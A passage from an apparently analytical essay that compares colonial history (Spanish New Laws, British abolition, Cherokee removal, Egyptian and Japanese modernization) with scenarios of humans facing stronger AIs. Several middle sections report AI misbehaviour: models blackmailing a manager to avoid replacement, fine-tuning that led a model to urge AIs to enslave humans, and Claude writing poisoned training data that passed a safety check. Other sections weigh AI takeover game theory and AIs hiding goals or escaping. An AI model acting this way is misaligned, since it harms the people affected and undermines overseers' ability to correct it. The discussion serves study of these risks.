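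In Peru that determination caused a revolt, led by Francisco Pizarro's brother Gonzalo. Opponents of the first viceroy, Blasco Núñez Vela, put him on a ship to Panama. The encyclopedia entry *Núñez Vela, Blasco (?–1546)* says he persuaded the captain to land him on the coast, where he began to raise an army. The rebels killed him in battle near Quito in January 1546. Burkholder's *New Laws of 1542* says Mexico's viceroy avoided a rebellion by not enforcing the disputed laws.

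In 1545, Charles let holders pass on their encomiendas for one more generation. He then sent Pedro de la Gasca to Peru with pardons to offer and, according to *Gasca, Pedro de la (1493–1567)*, the power to revoke the ban on inheritance. Gasca won over many of the rebels and captured Gonzalo Pizarro in 1548. Giving up the reform that the colonists hated most helped the Crown keep Peru.

The ban on slavery survived, but with large gaps. *Why Indigenous Slavery Continued in Spanish America after the New Laws* (2023) points out that owners could keep their slaves if they produced legal documents. In 1547 the Crown allowed colonists to enslave the Caribs, whom they accused of cannibalism and of attacking Puerto Rico. The New Laws did not free enslaved Africans either. Las Casas had suggested bringing more of them to the Caribbean to spare its Native people, but later bitterly regretted it.

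The reforms helped many people, and the encomienda lost importance over the following generations, though partly because epidemics killed so many of the workers. The laws came too late for most of the Native people of the larger Caribbean islands, who had died in the fifty years since Columbus landed.

### Sixty years against the slave trade

British ships carried 52% of the captives who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew more than half of the world's sugar. Parliament still banned the slave trade in 1807, and Britain then spent sixty years trying to make other countries stop too. In 1999 Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimated what this cost Britain.

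| Loss to Britain | Share of national income, yearly average 1808–1867 |
|---|---|
| Slave trading and supplies for slave traders | 0.55% |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% |
| Shipping sugar | 0.23% |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Navy, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |
| **Total given** | **1.78%** |

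The losses in the table add up to 1.95%. The stated total apparently leaves out exports to West Africa, perhaps because they overlap with supplies for slave traders. Either figure is far larger than the 0.23% of national income that rich countries gave in aid without commercial conditions between 1975 and 1996. About 5,000 British people also died in the campaign, mostly of disease.

The estimate includes government spending equal to only 0.14% of national income. Most of the rest is business that Britain gave up, so the estimate depends on how much British slave traders and sugar planters would have earned if the trade had stayed legal, which nobody can know precisely. But lost profit is the right thing to count in a comparison with AI, because an AI that spared people would mostly be giving up what it could have taken from them.

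The British naval patrols were less effective than their size might suggest. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), they used more than 14% of the fleet at their peak, captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that 525,000 captives were shipped across the Atlantic per decade between 1811 and 1850, a total of about 2.1 million. The trade fell sharply only after Brazil, by then its largest market, passed a law against it in 1850. Kaufmann and Pape give Britain much of the credit for that law too, because British warships had begun seizing slave ships in Brazilian waters.

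### Why Britain was willing to pay

Most Britons thought slavery was wrong by the mid-eighteenth century, but hardly anyone campaigned against it until the 1780s. Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about the history of abolition, discusses people who learned about the slave trade, found it horrifying and did nothing.

Kaufmann and Pape argue that abolitionists were willing to pay so much because they saw ending slavery as part of saving England, not because of concern for Africans. Most of the movement's core supporters were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, who believed that God punished nations for their sins. Some saw the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as a warning. The Dissenters also saw slave owners as allies of the bishops and aristocrats who denied them equal rights at home.

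The abolitionists also needed political luck. In 1791 and 1792 about 390,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade, equal to nearly a fifth of Britain's adult men. The House of Commons voted for abolition, but the House of Lords shelved it, and war with revolutionary France then made conservatives suspicious of every reform. By 1807 many conservatives wanted to show that Parliament listened to the public, and abolition threatened their power less than giving more people the vote would have. Slave owners had perhaps 20 to 36 firm supporters in the Commons, too few to stop it. After 1832 Dissenters made up about a fifth of the electorate and often held the balance between the two main parties.

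This explanation may underrate sympathy, since the campaigners' pamphlets dwelt on the captives' suffering. But it helps explain why such campaigns are so rare. This campaign was the only clear case Kaufmann and Pape found of a country sacrificing a great deal for a moral cause abroad.

### How a good cause became a reason for conquest

The antislavery campaign also gave Europeans a reason to intervene in Africa. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021), a history of humanitarian intervention, argues that the campaign created a new idea of using force to uphold a moral rule, and that opposition to slavery then guided "civilisational" action overseas. In 1851 the British navy attacked Lagos, in what is now Nigeria, and replaced its king with a rival who promised to end slave trading. Britain annexed the town ten years later. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes from the antislavery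 campaign that liberals should use force sparingly.

Leopold II presented his Congo colony as part of the fight against slave traders, which helped him gain power there. In 1890 an international conference against the slave trade let him charge import duties in the colony. Reformers in Britain and the United States later publicized his agents' hostage-taking and other abuses, and helped push Belgium to take the colony from him in 1908. The Congolese did not regain their independence until 1960.

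Abolitionists often had little respect for African societies. Kaufmann and Pape say the abolitionists wanted to turn freed people into pious Christians and docile, productive workers. An AI could similarly care about people and still take decisions away from them because it thought it knew better.

### The 1837 report and the protectors

Britain freed most of the slaves in its empire between 1834 and 1838, and paid their owners £20 million but the slaves nothing. Thomas Fowell Buxton, who had led the campaign in Parliament, then turned to the Native peoples whose land British settlers were taking. In 1837 a House of Commons committee that he led reported that settlers had exterminated the Native people of Newfoundland, and that Native peoples had an "incontrovertible right to their own soil". It added that treating them justly would cost less than fighting them. A recent war on the frontier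 of the Cape Colony, in southern Africa, had cost Britain nearly £242,000.

The committee's remedies were much milder than its findings. It recommended missionaries and official protectors, but did not ask Britain to stop founding colonies. It also advised against treaties with "uncivilized tribes". *The British and Foreign Aborigines Protection Society*, published in The Spectator, called this advice a "strange doctrine".

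In 1838 the Quaker James Backhouse posted copies of the 1837 Select Committee Report on Aborigines to at least 26 influential people in Australia. Edmonds and Laidlaw (2019), in *The curious colonial afterlife of the 1837 Select Committee Report on Aborigines*, find that many recipients, including clergymen and Quakers, took up a great deal of Aboriginal land anyway. They add that the Quakers behind the mailing objected to violence but rarely opposed colonization outright.

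The most ambitious experiment was at Port Phillip, the district around Melbourne. George Augustus Robinson, who had persuaded the last Aboriginal fighters in Tasmania to lay down their arms, became chief protector there, with four assistants. eMelbourne's *Port Phillip Protectorate* says the assistants came from England and were mostly schoolteachers. They had to travel with Aboriginal groups, learn their languages, set up schools and speak for them in court.

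The protectors also had to investigate killings, without any training in how to do so. *Superintendent La Trobe and the amenability of Aboriginal people to British law* (Thiele 2009) describes a protector who took sworn statements from two brothers confessing to the murder of several Aboriginal people. The law did not allow confessions under oath, so the prosecutor could not use the statements.

A bigger obstacle was that witnesses had to swear by a God and an afterlife, which excluded most Aboriginal people. Robinson said they were the only witnesses in nine out of ten cases of violence against them. New South Wales, which then included Port Phillip, passed a law in 1839 to admit their evidence, but the British government disallowed it. In 1843 Britain let colonies decide for themselves. By then the colony's legislature included elected members, and the ranchers occupying Aboriginal land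 had gained influence over it. The legislature rejected the change in 1844 and 1849.

While Charles La Trobe was superintendent of Port Phillip, from 1839, its courts convicted no Europeans of murdering an Aboriginal person but sentenced six Aboriginal people to death for attacks on Europeans. Public Record Office Victoria calls the protectorate "largely unsuccessful", and the colony abolished it at the end of 1849. Protection later became a form of control, and from 1869 Victoria's government could decide where Aboriginal people lived and who looked after their children.

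Christianity inspired many of the reformers, but courts also required a Christian oath, which kept Aboriginal witnesses from testifying. Sharing a moral tradition made it easier for Britons to persuade one another, though it helped people outside that tradition much less.

### Where reform worked

Reformers did best against British slave traders, who depended on British ports and laws and had few allies in Parliament. They did worse against colonists who lived months away by ship and controlled how officials applied the law. Success also depended on what the reform would take away. Abolition cost Britain a great deal of income but left its territory and power intact.

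Reformers seldom got land back or stopped others from taking it. American opponents of Cherokee removal, for example, lost by a few votes in the House of Representatives in 1830. One exception came after the Cape frontier war. Lord Glenelg, the colonial secretary, who shared Buxton's religious views, ordered the colony to return territory it had just annexed from the Xhosa, but Britain took it again in 1847.

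This record is discouraging for anyone relying on AIs that disapprove of theft but have little influence over the AIs committing it. Reformers also needed time, which people might not have if AI developed much faster than colonial societies did.

### Whether AIs care about people

In the 2025 LessWrong exchange about trading with ants, one commenter suggested that people hold back from exterminating mosquitoes partly out of empathy for nature. The commenter thought a superintelligence would have no such feeling for people unless developers worked much harder to create it. Empathy between very different minds is hard even to define, and developers would need to give an AI the right version of it. They would also have to make the AI want to help people, not just want people to think it was helping. Today's training methods adjust an AI's behaviour gradually, and nobody can reliably predict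 what goals will result.

Another commenter answered that developers do not have to define empathy, because language models learn from examples. These models start by imitating human writing, so they aren't a random draw from all possible minds. The commenter had been surprised by how much empathy models such as Claude showed, and saw no reason why greater intelligence should remove it.

The second commenter is right about how models learn. But an AI may give kind answers because it cares about people or because it has learned which answers people reward, and ordinary conversations do little to show which. Eighteenth-century Britons could also sincerely condemn the slave trade without giving up sugar. A better test is what an AI does when caring about someone conflicts with another goal.

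In 2025 Anthropic ran such a test on 16 models from several companies. In one scenario, a model working for a fictional firm learned that a manager planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose him, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of trials. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, and they knew of no case of this happening in real use. Anthropic's next generation of models almost never blackmailed him in this test, but they sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

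### How easily training can change an AI's values

Betley and colleagues, in work first released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. None of the examples dealt with how to treat people. Afterwards, about a fifth of the model's answers to a set of unrelated questions were harmful or hostile, and some recommended that AIs enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. When the training examples presented the flawed code as being for a security class, the effect disappeared. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of character who would secretly write bad code, and not just how to write it.

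That is worrying because a small amount of bad training changed much more than the behaviour it targeted. But the damage can be easy to repair. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a model's earlier behaviour. The effects of good training might therefore spread as widely as those of bad training, provided developers notice that something has gone wrong.

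They may not notice. In October 2026 Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety check but still corrupt a small research model. With enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by using fiction and role-play.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, takes the possibility of this kind of failure into account. It explains why Claude should care about people and behave ethically, but generally gives higher priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, because training may have given Claude mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Anthropic also hopes that good values will restrain Claude if its commitment to oversight fails. The constitution describes Anthropic's aims, and experiments like these are needed to find out how far the training achieves them.

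### Dissenters nobody designed

Las Casas profited from the conquest but later turned against it, while most of the Spaniards around him did not. Large human societies usually produce some dissenters without anyone planning it, because people differ in temperament, upbringing and experience. An AI's concern for people, by contrast, would come mostly from its training, which all copies of a model share.

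Suppose each of 1,000 minds has a 5% chance of caring enough to oppose a plan to rob people. If the chances are independent, about 50 of them will object, and at least a few almost certainly will. If the minds are identical copies in the same situation, the expected number of objectors is still 50, but there is a 95% chance that none will object and a 5% chance that all of them will.

Real copies would work on different tasks and see different information, so they would not always agree, and models from different companies might differ more. Copying could also help people. The three largest groups of Dissenters made up only about 3.5% of adults in England in 1807 and had to wait for a political opening. But if training succeeded, every copy of a model might refuse to take part in a theft, so whoever planned it would have to find other help.

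Anthropic tries to create this kind of refusal through its constitution, which tells Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. The constitution compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But a company or government that controls a model's training could try to remove the refusal from every copy at once, which Charles V could not have done to Spain's friars.

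Unlike the Aztecs and the Aboriginal people of Port Phillip, people facing stronger AIs can study and change those AIs' values. They can do this only while they control the training, so they would need to find any serious fault before the AIs could resist correction.

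## Whether treaties and shared law protected weaker peoples

If training does not give AIs a lasting concern for people, the law might still restrain them. Several optimists want to bring AIs into human law before AIs become stronger than humans, so that AIs have a stake in upholding it. The Cherokee case is a useful test of this idea, because few peoples tried harder to protect their land through a stronger neighbour's laws.

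### The Cherokee and American law

In the 1791 Treaty of Holston, the United States guaranteed the Cherokee all the land they had not given up and promised them farm tools. Cherokee women had farmed for centuries, but many families took up ploughs, looms and livestock, and a few rich planters bought enslaved people. In 1821 a silversmith named Sequoyah finished a writing system for the Cherokee language, and many people learned it within a few years. In 1827 the Cherokee adopted a constitution modelled on the American one, with a legislature, courts and a principal chief.

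In 1802 Jefferson's government had also promised Georgia that it would buy out all Native land within the state as soon as it could do so peaceably and on reasonable terms. But by the early 1820s the Cherokee had decided not to sell any more land. Their constitution alarmed Georgia's politicians, who saw a permanent government forming on land they expected to get. In December 1828 the state declared that its own laws would apply on Cherokee land. Thousands of gold miners arrived the next year, and Georgia barred the Cherokee from testifying against white people in its courts.

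In May 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which let the president offer Native nations land west of the Mississippi in exchange for their land in the east. The House of Representatives approved it by 102 votes to 97. The historian Claudio Saunt argues in *Unworthy republic* that removal was not inevitable and that southern slave owners helped to make it national policy. The slave states had about twenty extra seats in the House because the Constitution counted three-fifths of the people they enslaved.

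In 1831 the Supreme Court refused to hear a case brought by the Cherokee because it did not consider them a foreign nation. A year later, in *Worcester v. Georgia*, it held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. The case concerned a missionary whom Georgia had jailed for living among the Cherokee without a state licence. Georgia kept him in prison for months after the ruling, and President Jackson did nothing to make the state comply. He wrote to a friend that the decision had "fell still born". Georgia was soon giving away Cherokee land by lottery, and in 1835 the principal chief, John Ross, came home from Washington to find that a lottery winner had taken possession of his house.

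That December a small group with no authority from the Cherokee government signed the Treaty of New Echota. It gave up all the nation's eastern land for $5 million and territory in what is now Oklahoma. Ross sent Congress a protest with more than 15,000 signatures, but the Senate approved the treaty by one vote more than the two-thirds required. In 1838 soldiers forced most of the remaining Cherokee into camps, and about 16,000 people went west. Historians usually estimate that 4,000 died in the camps and on the journey, though some put the figure much lower or higher.

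The law came far too late for the people who had relied on the treaties in the 1830s, but it eventually helped their descendants somewhat, as the Treaty of Waitangi did for Māori. In 2020 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never abolished the reservation of the Creek, who had also moved to Oklahoma, and a state court soon applied the same reasoning to the Cherokee.

### Whether Jefferson's policy was working

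Assadi believes that Jefferson's policy of encouraging Native nations to farm was working well for the Cherokee until Jackson abandoned it. He told AXRP that modern farming might need only a tenth of their land, so Americans could have the rest and "everybody wins". Jefferson sometimes described the policy that way too. He wrote in *To Benjamin Hawkins* in February 1803 that hunting no longer supported the Indians and that farming would let them live on much less land. He saw "a coincidence of interests" between their need for less land and American settlers' desire for more.

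Nine days later Jefferson was much harsher in a private letter to William Henry Harrison, the governor of the Indiana Territory. He said he would be glad to see influential Indians run up debts at government trading houses, because people with debts they could not pay "become willing to lop them off by a cession of lands". He expected American settlements to gradually surround the Indians, who would either become citizens or move beyond the Mississippi. If any tribe went to war, he thought the government should seize all of that tribe's land as an example to others. The historian Michael Leroy Oberg thinks this letter captures Jefferson's Indian policy better than most.

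Jefferson was in a hurry partly because France was about to take back Louisiana, and he wanted American settlers along the Mississippi first. When he bought Louisiana later that year, he gained somewhere to send the eastern nations, so removal was already one of his options.

His methods also did more harm than "everybody wins" suggests. American negotiators secretly promised the Cherokee chief Doublehead land for his help with a sale, and other Cherokee killed him in 1807. In 1805 the Choctaw gave up about 4 million acres, largely to pay trading debts. AIs that lent people money could acquire their land the same way without breaking any law.

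Assadi's reading has a bigger problem. Jefferson assumed that better farmers would need less land and sell the rest, but the Cherokee became better farmers and stopped selling. Their success gave them more reason to stay and a government that could refuse to sell land, and it made Georgia more determined to remove them.

### Who profited from removal

Assadi calls Jackson's decision irrational because it led other nations to distrust American promises and made later wars worse. There is some evidence for this. The Seminole in Florida fought removal for seven years, in a war that cost the United States more than $30 million and in which about 1,500 American soldiers died. The later wars in the West are harder to blame on what happened to the Cherokee. Many western nations signed treaties after 1838, and those that fought usually had grievances of their own, such as settlers on their land or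 payments that never came.

A newspaper review, *‘Unworthy Republic’ Takes an Unflinching Look at Indian Removal in the 1830s*, reports that the government budgeted $500,000 for removing all the eastern nations and spent about $75 million. It recovered some of this by selling land. Sales of public land brought in about $25 million in 1836 alone, though only part of that land had come from removal. The government might have made a small profit or a large loss, depending on which sales and wars one counts.

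Many individuals gained. The Atlantic describes white Mississippians rushing into Choctaw houses and harvesting the crops. The economists Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie found that winners in Georgia's 1832 lottery received land worth close to the median wealth. Planters got excellent cotton land, mostly from the Choctaw, Chickasaw and Creek, and brought in enslaved people to work it. New York investors helped finance the business. According to The Atlantic, about 80,000 Native people were expelled and more than 25,000 died.

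Removal could therefore harm the country as a whole and still benefit the people who pushed for it. Assadi treats the United States as one person weighing gains and losses. He told AXRP that the government should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land. His interviewer, Filan, pointed out that the government would have had trouble policing its own president. Assadi answered that this only showed the country had a bad political system or voters with bad preferences. But many of those voters wanted land and got it, and AIs could have the same motive.

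Fear of losing their own land next did not restrain Georgia's white landowners either. They had no reason to expect the state to raffle off their farms, and many had entered the lottery.

### How small trades could prevent a war

Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* makes the most detailed proposal for sharing law with AIs. It considers AIs with goals that conflict with ours and enough power to do great harm, but not enough to be sure of winning a war without heavy losses. Each side can either attack, by trying to disempower the other permanently, or leave the other alone.

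| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

With these illustrative numbers, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. Threatening to punish AIs for bad behaviour would not help, because they would already expect people to switch them off or retrain them.

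Salib and Goldstein doubt that a simple right not to be deleted would help much either. Suppose people promised to treat AIs a little better while still making them work for human goals. The AIs would need more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to fighting, and people would need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving AIs alone. Both conditions can hold if there is 5,000 to divide, but not if there is only 3,999. People would also be giving something up and getting nothing in return, so AIs would have good reason to doubt the promise.

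Humans and AIs could not rely on a contract not to fight, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But a court could enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for some computing time to use as it likes. AIs would also need property rights, so that nobody could confiscate what they earned, and the right to sue people who harmed them.

Suppose each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by a surprise attack, and the two can keep trading. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more trades. This is too optimistic, because if later gains lose value quickly enough, no number of trades will add up to 5,000. For trading to match the attack in this example, each trade must be worth at least 99.94% as much as the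 one before it. This means that two sides trading daily must value gains next year at least about 80% as much as gains this year, while two sides trading monthly must value them more than 99% as much.

Even when trade is worth more than an attack, either side might still attack because it expects the other to. How confident it must be of the other's good intentions depends on how much lasting trade is worth:

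| Value of lasting trade to each side | Chance that the other side will trade, above which trading is better |
|---|---|
| 5,100 | 91% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |

This is one reason Salib and Goldstein want people to grant AIs rights early, while people could still force them to work for nothing. Giving up that advantage would be better evidence of good intentions than a promise, because people would lose something by doing it.

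Some research links trade between groups to more peaceful relations. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence, and Israelis became more likely to vote for peace after researchers gave them the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares. The Cherokee had also traded with their white neighbours for generations, but Georgia could take their land without losing much business.

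### Whether AIs must want human labour

Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if people have nothing left to sell. They hope comparative advantage will postpone this for a long time, and think the outcome depends on what AIs are short of. An AI short of computer chips might pay people to look after its machines, because people don't need advanced chips to live. An AI short of energy would be much more dangerous, because people use energy too, and would use more of it than the AI to do the same work. The AI would therefore prefer to take the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

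Barnett made a similar proposal in 2024 in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He expects some AIs to have goals of their own well before they are strong enough to take over. Such an AI might try to escape, or hide its goals for fear that its owners would change them. If it could legally own itself, earn money and make contracts, it could pursue its goals openly and would have less reason to deceive. Barnett thinks people should seriously consider granting these freedoms to AIs that demand them, though he also favours some controls on AIs.

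| | Why AIs would leave people alone | Must AIs want human labour? |
|---|---|---|
| **Salib and Goldstein** | They gain more from trading with people than from fighting them | Yes, in the long run |
| **Barnett** | They can pursue their goals legally, and people become too weak to be worth attacking | No |
| **Assadi** | Robbing people would make their own property less secure | No |

Barnett compares people in the distant future to today's hunter-gatherers, who are easy to harm but seldom get in anyone's way. He recognizes that people destroy wild animals' habitats without meaning to harm them, but he expects humans to fare better than those animals because humans can negotiate and might enhance their own abilities. Like Assadi, he thinks AIs may protect weaker minds because the AIs expect to become outdated themselves. The comparison is not very comforting, however, because many hunter-gatherers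 lost their land to farmers and miners.

Salib and Goldstein also take AIs' goals as given, while Assadi expects wages to give companies a reason to align their AIs. He argues that fear of revolt is a weaker incentive. He told AXRP that after Nat Turner's 1831 slave revolt in Virginia, someone in the state's debate over abolition compared slavery to keeping a tiger farm, which may profit the owner but also endangers the neighbours. An AI company would likewise bear only part of the damage from a revolt.

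### When the rule-makers become the weaker side

The Cherokee asked the courts of an already much stronger country to protect them. People are stronger than AIs today, so they would write the rules and grant the rights, then hope that AIs kept respecting both after becoming stronger. People would be in the Cherokee's position only after that change, when they would rely on courts and police that AIs could overrule.

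Mexican Texas is a closer parallel to the first stage. In the 1820s Mexico gave land in Texas to American settlers who promised to obey its laws, and within about ten years they greatly outnumbered the Mexicans there. The settlers rebelled in 1835, after quarrels over immigration and slavery and after President Santa Anna took power from the states. They won independence the next year.

The settlers' new republic in Texas continued to recognize most Mexican land titles, including the ones their own farms depended on. This supports Assadi's view that newcomers will keep a property system they have come to rely on. But the system protected the settlers much better than the Mexicans who had lived there before them. The Mexicans soon lost most of their political influence, and many lost their land. Juan Seguín, who had fought for Texas's independence and then become mayor of San Antonio, fled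 to Mexico in 1842.

### Whether AIs would use their rights to outgrow the rules

AIs could use their earnings to buy computing power, weapons or political influence until they no longer needed to trade. To reduce this risk, Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons or politics, and would require them to report how they used their computing power. They would not give AIs a right to copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They note that punishment would become a real threat, because AIs with property would have something to lose.

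They also want people to find better ways to increase what AIs could lose by attacking. An off-switch that worked only some of the time would help, as would a system that disabled advanced chip production if AIs seized power. Losing those chips might hurt AIs far more than people.

Salib and Goldstein's boldest claim is that where rights for AIs matter at all, they are much more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. In their model, AIs of moderate power will almost certainly attack if they have no rights, so at worst rights delay the war. But they acknowledge that a delay could let the AIs become strong enough to win easily. If people could keep such AIs under control without granting them rights, or train them to have better goals, granting rights might create a new danger.

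The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubted that rights would make AIs more honest. He compared Barnett's argument to giving burglars money so they don't have to sneak in at night. Wherever people draw the line, he argued, a selfish AI will look for ways to cross it. An AI that wants paperclips can make more of them if it can own property, and perhaps even more if it can also secretly start a pandemic. Barnett replied, much as Assadi does, that an AI of roughly human ability would get more paperclips by trading than by risking punishment for crimes.

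They also disagreed about why people obey laws. Byrnes thought nearly everyone wants the approval of people they respect, which makes it fairly easy to find honest police officers and judges. If most AIs lacked this desire, he saw no reason to trust the AIs enforcing the law. Barnett answered that people mostly learned to respect property and contracts because doing so works, and that AIs would learn the same thing. Georgia's treatment of the Cherokee supports Byrnes's worry about enforcement, because state officials respected property and contracts among white citizens but ignored a Supreme Court ruling that protected those of the Cherokee.

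Another commenter, who works on ways to stop AIs misusing the access people give them, preferred to pay AIs for their work and keep the security measures, as a bank pays its tellers and also guards against theft by them. Barnett thought that AIs without rights would not believe they would ever get to spend the money. He asked readers to imagine that aliens had created them in a laboratory. The aliens would freeze them if they admitted to having different goals, but promised to compensate them later. The commenter agreed that legal rights would make such a promise more believable, but said that a government could take those rights away too.

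Salib and Goldstein expect people to cancel AIs' rights if AIs ever do something terrible, and they count this as a reason not to worry about granting rights too early. But the easier the rights are to cancel, the less reason AIs have to rely on them. If people made the rights very hard to cancel, AIs might trust them more, but people would have fewer ways to respond if AIs began to become too powerful for the law to restrain.

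## How Japan, Egypt and the Ottoman Empire tried to catch up

A people that cannot count on a stronger neighbour's laws or conscience can try to become strong itself. Historians call it defensive modernization when a threatened state adopts its rivals' weapons, industry and institutions to stay independent. Siam and Ethiopia did some of this, though rivalry among the European powers also helped them. Egypt, the Ottoman Empire and Japan went further and tried to rebuild their whole states, with very different results.

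| | Egypt | Ottoman Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main reforms** | 1812–1840 | Edicts of 1839 and 1856 | From 1868 |
| **Treaty limiting its control of trade** | 1838 | 1838 | 1858 |
| **Where the money came from** | Crop monopolies, then foreign loans from 1862 | Taxes, and foreign loans from 1854 | Mostly a land tax, from 1873 |
| **Default before 1914** | 1876 | 1875 | None |
| **Position by 1914** | Under British occupation since 1882 | Independent but much smaller, with creditors collecting some of its taxes | Legal equality since 1899 and control of its tariffs since 1911 |

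### Muhammad Ali's factories and army

Egypt started first. Muhammad Ali, an Ottoman officer, became its governor in 1805. From 1812 his government made itself the only buyer of wheat and rice, and later of cotton and other crops. *Did Muhammad Ali Foster Industrialization in Early 19th Century Egypt?* (Panza and Williamson, 2013) reports that in 1830 the government sold wheat abroad for more than three times what it had paid farmers. Muhammad Ali spent the money on canals, an army and state cotton mills, which got their cotton at the low price the government paid farmers. Panza and Williamson estimate from one factory's accounts that paying the world price for cotton would have raised a mill's costs by about 80%. Officials also stamped Egyptian cloth and punished people who had unstamped cloth.

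By 1834 Egypt tied with Spain for fifth place in the world in cotton spindles per person. Many historians still consider Ali's programme a failure, partly because so few of the machines ran on steam or water power. Panza and Williamson reply that muscle power made sense where labour was cheap and fuel was expensive. They also think that without Ali's policies, an export boom would have wiped out Egyptian industry. While he ruled, the price of Egypt's exports rose by almost 5% a year relative to the price of its imports, and a boom like that draws workers out of manufacturing and into export crops.

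They are probably right, but the mills were still fragile. In 1838 Egyptian cotton cloth cost 16% more than English cloth of the same quality, and by 1840 Ali was closing mills that lost money. Panza and Williamson don't ask whether the policies justified the great harm they did to Egyptians. Fahmy, in *The Era of Muhammad Ali Pasha, 1805-1848*, reports that as many as 300,000 people worked on a canal to Alexandria in a single month of 1819. Some contemporaries thought 100,000 died building it.

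In 1822 Ali began to conscript farmers, about 4,000 at first. Just over ten years later he had 130,000 troops, and French veterans of Napoleon's wars had taught their officers. When people in Upper Egypt rebelled in 1824, one of the new regiments killed 4,000 of them. Arabic speakers could not rise above captain, because Ali did not want ordinary Egyptians to have leaders who might challenge him.

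In October 1827, while his forces were fighting Greek rebels for the Ottoman sultan, Egypt's ruler Muhammad Ali wrote to his agent in Istanbul that "the Europeans are way ahead of us". Two weeks later, a British, French and Russian fleet destroyed most of his navy at Navarino, in Greece, in less than three hours.

Ali built another fleet and turned against the sultan. His army took Syria, and in June 1839 it routed the Ottomans at Nezib. Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia feared that the Ottoman Empire would collapse, so they took the sultan's side. According to a note in the US State Department's *Convention of the 15th July, 1840*, they offered Ali hereditary rule over Egypt and lifetime rule over southern Syria if he accepted within ten days. He let the deadline pass. British ships then bombarded Beirut, and the allies captured the fortress of Acre.

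In 1841 Muhammad Ali accepted worse terms. His family kept Egypt, but his peacetime army could have no more than 18,000 men, and Egypt had to obey the sultan's treaties, including an 1838 commercial treaty with Britain that banned monopolies. His mills therefore lost much of their business with the army, their biggest customer, as well as the monopoly system that had supplied them with cheap cotton.

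### Debts to foreign lenders

The sultans were reforming too. In 1826 Mahmud II destroyed the Janissaries, an old infantry corps that had blocked changes to the army. An edict of 1839 promised Ottoman subjects security of life and property, fairer taxes and limits on military service. Another, in 1856, promised non-Muslims equal treatment in schools, courts and government jobs. Both edicts were partly appeals for European support. The first came during the crisis with Ali, and the second at the end of the Crimean War, in which Britain and France had fought beside the Ottomans against Russia.

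The Ottoman Empire took its first foreign loan in 1854 to pay for the Crimean War. It kept borrowing, often to cover deficits and repay older loans, and in October 1875 it announced it would pay in cash only half of the interest it owed. In 1881 it agreed to a debt administration run by the lenders' representatives, who collected more than a quarter of the state's revenue and passed it on to the creditors.

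Egypt's debts grew even faster relative to its size. Ali's successors borrowed to pay for railways, palaces and the Suez Canal, encouraged by a few years of high cotton prices caused by the American Civil War. By 1876 Egypt owed around £90 million, roughly ten times the government's yearly revenue, and it stopped paying. Country Studies, a series of handbooks from the US Library of Congress, explains that a law of 1880 gave half of the government's revenue to its creditors. Foreign control angered landowners, religious scholars and army officers, who formed a nationalist movement under Colonel Ahmad Urabi. In 1882 British forces defeated him and occupied the country.

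The Ottomans owed more than Egypt but kept their independence, so debt alone does not explain Britain's occupation of Egypt. *Political Control and Military Conquest*, a chapter on Egypt in a book about foreign control of government debts, treats the country as an exception because foreign control there led to colonization. In *Leveraging Foreign Control*, Tuncer (2020) argues that the Ottoman outcome depended on world politics as well as the empire's own institutions. Britain badly wanted to protect the canal and could occupy Egypt alone, while any power that tried to take Istanbul would have risked war with the others.

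### How Japan paid for its reforms

Japan had kept most foreigners out for two centuries when the United States sent warships in 1853 to demand that it open its ports. Japan signed a first treaty in 1854. Treaties in 1858 opened the country to trade, took away its right to set tariffs, and let foreigners in Japan be tried by their own consuls instead of Japanese courts.

Japan was hardly a single state at the time. The shogun, its most powerful lord, directly ruled only about 15% of it (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng 2018, *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence*). Some 260 other lords ruled domains with their own armies, taxes and laws. Two of the strongest domains, Satsuma and Choshu, fought the foreigners in the 1860s, and Western ships bombarded both. In 1868 they and their allies overthrew the shogun in the name of the emperor. They had promised to "expel the barbarians", but once in power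 they began copying the West.

By 1873 the new government had replaced the domains with prefectures and introduced conscription, public schools and a land tax of 3% of a plot's assessed value. As many as 100,000 farmers joined some of the revolts against these changes, and in a few places people believed officials were taking blood and sending it along the new telegraph lines to foreigners who drank it. The government crushed the revolts and often executed their leaders, but it also made concessions, cutting the land tax to 2.5% in 1877 and compulsory schooling from eight years to three in 1880.

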